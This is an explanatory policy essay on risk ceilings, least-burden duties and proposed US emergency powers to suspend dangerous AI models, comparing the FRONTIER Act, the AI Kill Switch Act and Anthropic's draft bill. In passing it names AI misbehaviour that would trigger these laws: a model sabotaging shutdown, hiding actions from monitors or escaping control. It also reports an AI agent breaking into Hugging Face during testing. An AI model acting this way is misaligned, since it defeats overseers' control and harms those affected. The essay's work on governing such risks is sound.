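Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more willing to slow AI development. He mainly worries that people could lose control of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans. If making these systems safe takes longer than a race between developers allows, humanity needs to be able to slow down, so he wants governments to create the means to do so in advance.

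Carlsmith concedes that restraint has serious downsides. It delays the benefits of AI and leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. International enforcement could concentrate power in a single project or country, and democracies that slowed down might lose ground to authoritarian states. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that existential catastrophes unrelated to AI have a 0.1% chance of occurring each year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks delaying for a few years would easily achieve reductions of this size per year, but delaying for decades might not.

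A long pause would also be hard to maintain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

He therefore warns against demanding a formal proof of safety, or some other very high absolute standard, before lifting a pause. Other dangers continue during the pause, so each extra year has to reduce the risk from AI enough to justify the wait.

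### Risk ceilings

A risk ceiling is an absolute standard of this kind. It sets a maximum tolerable probability for a harm before anyone weighs the costs of control. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on the risk society had been willing to tolerate from the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

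The approach began with nuclear power. After the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended a public account of which risks were tolerable, and HSE produced one. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the framework to other industries. Below the ceiling, the gross disproportion test still applies. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which covers sites that store dangerous chemicals, adds that the test should account for large numbers of people dying at once.

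Enforcement is weaker than the ceiling suggests. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains how to decide whether risks at such sites are "as low as reasonably practicable". It notes that current policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, where many people could die together though each person's risk is low.

Risk ceilings may suit the way people think about very bad outcomes. Sunstein describes research in which people chose a principle for distributing goods. Most chose the highest average that left nobody below a minimum, rejecting both maximin and the highest possible average. A risk ceiling similarly rules out the worst options and leaves the rest to be compared on other grounds.

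The British figure is hard to apply to larger disasters. A 1 in 5,000 annual chance of 50 deaths equals 0.01 expected deaths a year. If a regulator kept expected deaths at that level, the limit for an attack that could kill 5 million people would be 1 in 500 million a year, and no test could show that the risk was that low. If it kept the 1 in 5,000 limit whatever the death toll, none of the four controls in the earlier example would meet it, because even suspension left a risk of 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300.

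AI risks are much harder to estimate than those at a chemical plant. Engineers know from long experience how often valves and alarms fail, and they can count the people living nearby. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a hosted model causes a catastrophe less than once in 5,000 years, a developer would need about 15,000 years of operation without one. Running many models at once would shorten the wait, but only if they were equally dangerous and had the same safeguards.

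### A ceiling first, then the least burdensome control

A risk ceiling could supply the level of protection that a least-burden duty needs. The proposal to combine them works as follows:

1. A public body can set a ceiling on the probability of a defined catastrophe without putting a price on it.
2. An option above the ceiling is unacceptable, whatever benefits it offers.
3. The regulator can tell, reliably enough to act, which controls keep the risk below the ceiling.
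4. A regulator must justify a restriction to the people it burdens. If a milder control meets the ceiling, the extra protection from a harsher one is not a sufficient justification.
5. The regulator should therefore choose the least burdensome control that meets the ceiling.

The HSE's criterion supports the first premise, since it refers to what society had tolerated, not to the value of 50 lives. The fourth premise is too strong. If a small change to a filter would halve the remaining risk and inconvenience almost nobody, the regulator should require it even when the old filter meets the ceiling. British law requires further precautions below the ceiling, and an AI rule could require those that burden users very little.

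In the four-control example, lowering the ceiling from 0.2% to 0.1% adds $2.4 billion a year to the burden. Critics can say that a legislature choosing 0.2% has decided, without admitting it, that the extra safety isn't worth the money.

Supporters can reply that legislators may have other reasons for their choice, such as matching the risks that the public accepts from other industries or limiting the danger that a company may impose on strangers for profit. Legislators can therefore set a ceiling without pricing the catastrophe, but the ceiling still imposes a burden. They could ask to see the burden at several possible ceilings before they vote, though their choice would then depend partly on it. The ceiling would still prevent officials from accepting more risk from a company they favoured.

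**Nobody can measure compliance with a risk ceiling.** With a ceiling, a regulator doesn't have to price a catastrophe but still has to estimate its probability. Suppose the regulator expects two serious attempts a year to make a virus with the model's help, and estimates that 10% will get past the safeguards and 1% of those will succeed. The yearly risk is then about 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.2%. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.007% to 5.4%.

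The regulator could instead set conditions that inspectors can check, such as a maximum share of expert testers who get past the safeguards. It could also compare the range with the ceiling, passing a control if the whole range is below the ceiling and failing it if the whole range is above. If the ceiling falls within the range, the regulator could allow only hosted access for a limited number of users while it collects evidence.

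Courts can enforce the duty these rules place on developers, but compliance doesn't show that the assumptions connecting a filter test to the chance of a pandemic are correct. The range is so wide that almost any plausible ceiling falls inside it. The result therefore depends on the rule for doubtful cases, much as it depends on the burden of proof under a least-burden duty.

**Restricting access may itself cause a catastrophe.** A ceiling that covers only attacks could lead the regulator to suspend the vaccine model and cause more deaths than it prevents. Applying the ceiling to the combined chance of catastrophe from attacks and from restriction fixes this.

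All the figures here and in the next table are invented. A catastrophe is any event that causes at least a million deaths. The attack risks come from the four-control example. The other risks are based on an assumed 1% yearly chance of a severe natural pandemic. If one occurs, suspension has a 25% chance of delaying vaccines enough to cause a million deaths, vetting has an 8% chance, and each of the two milder controls has a 2% chance.

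| Control | Risk from attack | Risk from delayed vaccines | Combined yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 0.40% | 0.02% | 0.42% |
| Filters with identity checks | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.17% |
| Vetted partners only | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Suspension | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.28% |

With a ceiling of 0.2%, suspension fails even though it prevents the most attacks. Identity checks and vetting both pass, and the regulator should choose identity checks because they burden people less. If the ceiling covered only attacks, suspension would pass too.

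Counting both risks answers the objection in principle, but the regulator then needs a second set of uncertain estimates. It also needs a fallback, because no control meets a combined ceiling of 0.1%. The natural fallback would be vetting, which leaves the lowest combined risk. Carlsmith's warning applies here too, because if the regulator insisted on 0.1% for attacks alone and suspended the model until a developer could prove compliance, the risk from late vaccines would continue every year.

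The combined ceiling also gives equal weight to a death from an attack and a death that an earlier vaccine would have prevented. Some people would object because they think a government has a stronger duty not to obstruct medical research than to stop criminals from misusing it. Others would hold a developer more responsible for helping an attacker than for failing to help a patient. A legislature could set separate ceilings for the two risks, but it would then have to decide how many deaths of one kind it would accept to prevent deaths of the other.

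## Emergency powers over AI models in proposed US law

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026 using export controls that Congress had written for other purposes. Several proposals would create a power designed for AI emergencies. Their drafters have had to decide how dangerous a model must be before officials can stop it, and whether officials must try milder measures first.

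None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. The most detailed is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Trahan is now reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She published an outline of her changes on 19 November but had not released new bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the July text is still the current version. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control. President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring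 AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, release of it or internal use of it. An order could cover all or part of these activities, and could apply only to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or only to use without a specified safeguard. The Secretary could therefore require an identity check, bar one group of customers or withdraw the model from everyone.

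The Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the possible harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That harm must come from a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

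Together, these definitions require that the risk exist now, even if the harm is years away. Suppose a model could help someone make a virus, but the work would take two years. The risk exists today, so the Secretary could arguably suspend the model today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly than the bill defines it. The bill also sets no probability threshold for "material", so the level of protection depends on how the Secretary interprets that word.

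The bill partly adopts the idea of marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already get from sources other than general-purpose AI models, so a developer could point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that other models could find the same software flaws, would be much weaker under this rule. However, the bill covers only weapons assistance that is not "publicly available", so the company could still argue that help from a rival's public model counts as publicly available.

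### Issuing an order and lifting one

The bill comes closest to a least-burden duty in its rule for ending an order. The Secretary must lift an order "in whole or in part" if the restricted activity would not present an imminent catastrophic risk "to that extent". If vetted hospitals could use a suspended model safely, the Secretary must restore their access, even if the developer has changed nothing. If a new filter makes the model safe for everyone, the Secretary must lift the whole order.

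No such rule applies when the Secretary issues an order. Once he has found an imminent catastrophic risk, he can choose any restriction without having to compare it with a milder one. The order must describe a corrective action if one could end the danger, but the Secretary can act even if he hasn't identified one. Section 8 doesn't prevent him from suspending a model that the developer could have fixed.

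Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides the danger is too close to allow time for this. If the developer installs a better filter in time, there is no longer a reason for an order.

The Secretary's duty to lift unnecessary restrictions begins as soon as an order takes effect, so the Secretary should narrow an order that was too broad from the start. In practice, though, the developer has to persuade the same official who issued the order to change it. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift an order. The developer also has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request.

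At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof. The Secretary also doesn't have to prove that milder controls would fail, although the Fifth Circuit required the EPA to do so in the asbestos case. The Secretary may appoint an officer to run the hearing.

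A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and under section 8 a suspension of that length could begin and end without any judge examining the evidence.

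A court can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. As in the airbag case, the Secretary would have to consider obvious alternatives but could reject them for plausible reasons.

There is a reasonable case for asking less of officials on the first day than a month later, when they have the developer's evidence, as trade law does with provisional import restrictions. The weakness is that no independent judge can enforce the stricter rule during those first weeks.

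Even the rule for lifting orders leaves out most of the people a restriction burdens. Only the developer can apply to have an order lifted, and section 8 does not mention what users lose. Suppose the developer could make a model safe either by having it refuse all biology questions or by vetting biologists. The Secretary would have to lift the order either way, so the developer could choose whichever was cheaper for itself.

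### A cost-benefit test without a method

The FRONTIER Act uses a different test for routine oversight. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verifier to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

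This is a cost-benefit test, but the definition includes no method for applying it. It sets no value for a death and doesn't specify whose benefits count, over how many years, or what to do when nobody can justify a probability. Circular A-4 answers some of these questions for federal agencies but doesn't bind private verifiers. Each licence applicant would propose its own measures and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether they were adequate.

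The earlier example of four controls, where the yearly risk was 1% without controls, 0.40% with filters and 0.15% with identity checks added, shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the model brings benefits of $200 billion a year:

- If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss without any controls is $100 billion a year. The benefits are larger, so the model passes with no mitigation at all.
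- If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the expected loss is $1,000 billion without controls, $400 billion with filters and $150 billion with identity checks. The model passes only if the developer checks identities.

Competent verifiers could use either figure, so a developer would have a reason to hire one with the lower estimate. The Under Secretary could prevent this by requiring every verifier to use the same range of losses.

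The first result shows a separate flaw in the bill's definition. Filters would cost $0.2 billion a year and reduce the expected loss by $60 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require them. The definition doesn't, because it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, regardless of whether a cheap control would reduce that risk further. It therefore allows more danger from more useful models. The Under Secretary's rules could correct this too, by requiring verifiers to compare the available controls.

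The definition doesn't limit emergency orders. A verifier could find that a model's benefits far outweighed its risk, and the Secretary could still suspend the model because a catastrophic risk was present. However, a verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

### The other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), proposed by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. In December 2026 the bill was still in committee. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, an order must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. Officials could begin by limiting access or disabling one capability.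 This is the clearest duty of restraint in any of the proposals, and it applies from the start.

The bill also doesn't require officials to forecast a catastrophe, because they can act only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The drawback is that officials must wait for some harm or misbehaviour before they can act.

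The bill's coverage also has gaps. Broadband Breakfast reports that it applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which, read literally, exempts a newly released model. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

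Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, the Commerce Department could halt an AI model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to order it, and no other agency could halt one, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Commerce could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

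If a case goes to a judge, a least-burden duty might apply even if the draft doesn't mention one. Judges considering an injunction normally weigh the hardship on each side and the public interest, so they could consider a hospital's loss of access. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should burden a defendant no more than necessary to give the other side complete relief. Congress can change these rules, and the FRONTIER Act partly changes them by directing judges to enforce an emergency order without the usual showing of irreparable harm.

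Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge this in court. The Commerce Secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, which would move some of the burden of proof onto the developer, as British safety law does. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. The negotiators do not appear to have introduced a bill by December.

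Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary reviews of new models in June 2026, is already in force but gives officials no power to stop a model. The government had not published the framework for the reviews as of October.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Present or impending risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Loss of control, or 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended AI conduct | Imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | A model that officials judge unsafe | None |
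| **Scope** | Any part of development, release or internal use | Anything from blocking accounts to full shutdown | Release or use | Release | Voluntary review for up to 30 days before release |
| **Duty to try milder means** | A chance to fix the problem first, if time allows; later, a duty to lift unnecessary restrictions | The order must be proportionate | Perhaps, under the usual rules for injunctions | Undecided | None needed |
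| **Proof** | Commerce shows "adequate evidence" at its own hearing | Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred | Commerce persuades a judge | Developers may have to show reasonable precautions | None |
| **Expiry** | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Unclear | Unclear | Undecided | When the review ends |
| **Review** | Court review of final orders, for arbitrariness | Starts with a request to the Homeland Security Secretary | A judge decides before any halt | Challenge in federal court | None needed |

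Some members of Congress want to avoid case-by-case decisions. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until there is a new federal agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### An emergency with 48 hours to act

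Suppose intelligence officials learn at noon on a Friday that an unidentified group is using an AI model to make a virus that could kill thousands of people. By noon on Sunday, the group will have all the help it needs. The model went on sale three months ago and runs only on the developer's servers. The developer can switch it off within an hour or block all biology questions within six hours, and either step would stop the group.

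The FRONTIER Act clearly covers this danger. With 48 hours left, the Secretary would struggle to claim there was no time for notice, so he should give the developer a chance to block biology questions that evening. If he suspended the whole model anyway, the developer could add the block and apply on Saturday to restore everything else. The Secretary could take two weeks to reply. If he wrongly refused, people who used the model for accounting or translation could go without it for up to 45 days before a judge could intervene.

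The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't apply to this model. The model is doing what its users ask, so nobody has lost control of it, and after three months on sale it may not have earned enough to qualify. If the Act did apply, it would require a proportionate response, and blocking biology questions would meet that requirement well.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need a court order that weekend. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and the judge could limit this one to biology. The order could still come too late if officials were slow to assemble their evidence, some of which would probably be secret. It would also be too late if the judge took until Monday to decide, because the group would have finished by then.

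The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, concerns the release of models, but this model is already on sale. Executive Order 14409 would only let officials ask the developer for help.

A responsible developer would probably block biology questions as soon as officials warned it, so which law is in force matters most if the developer refuses or doesn't believe the warning. At present, the government could try export controls again, as it did in June. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would each rule that out by making its own procedure the only one for dangers of this kind, and that procedure would then have to work in time.

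### What critics say

Critics of Anthropic's draft argue that its thresholds are too high. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. But the thresholds in that draft and in the FRONTIER Act concern what a model might do, so a model that could help start a pandemic would easily exceed the threshold of 50 deaths. That threshold excludes smaller dangers, such as an attack on one hospital that might kill a dozen patients. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold of 10 deaths, but counts only deaths that have already occurred. For an attack that takes months to prepare, the imminence requirement in Anthropic's draft may be a greater obstacle than the death threshold.

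The second complaint, raised in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, is that a company is helping to write the rules for its own industry. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that developers could pay the evaluators who assess them. The draft forbids payments that depend on the results, and Anthropic has called its proposals sensible. The thresholds resemble those in California law and the FRONTIER Act, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic is favoring itself.

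Anthropic's interest is more obvious in the requirement for a judge, because it would have prevented Commerce from acting alone against Fable 5. The company also objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions, and disagreements with Anthropic helped put the Senate agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, relaying a Punchbowl report. Some safety advocates were angry that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

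Requiring a judge also protects people other than Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could suspend the model of a company that had annoyed the president, have his own officer run the hearing, and let the order lapse after 45 days without ever facing a court. He would have to send the order to Congress within three days but would have to publish only final orders. The bill does prevent him from issuing successive provisional orders on the same facts. It also bars other officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could avoid that bar by giving a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, one of the grounds Commerce used in June.

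Requiring a judge's approval first creates the opposite danger, because an attack can spread while lawyers prepare their case. Congress could reduce both dangers by letting the Secretary act at once but ending the order after three days unless a judge confirmed it. To extend the order beyond a few weeks, the government would have to show the judge that no milder control was enough. In the Friday emergency, the group would lose access that afternoon, and the developer could argue for a biology block before a judge by Monday. Judges often defer to officials on national security, so the developer might still lose, but the government would have to present its evidence to someone outside the department that issued the order.
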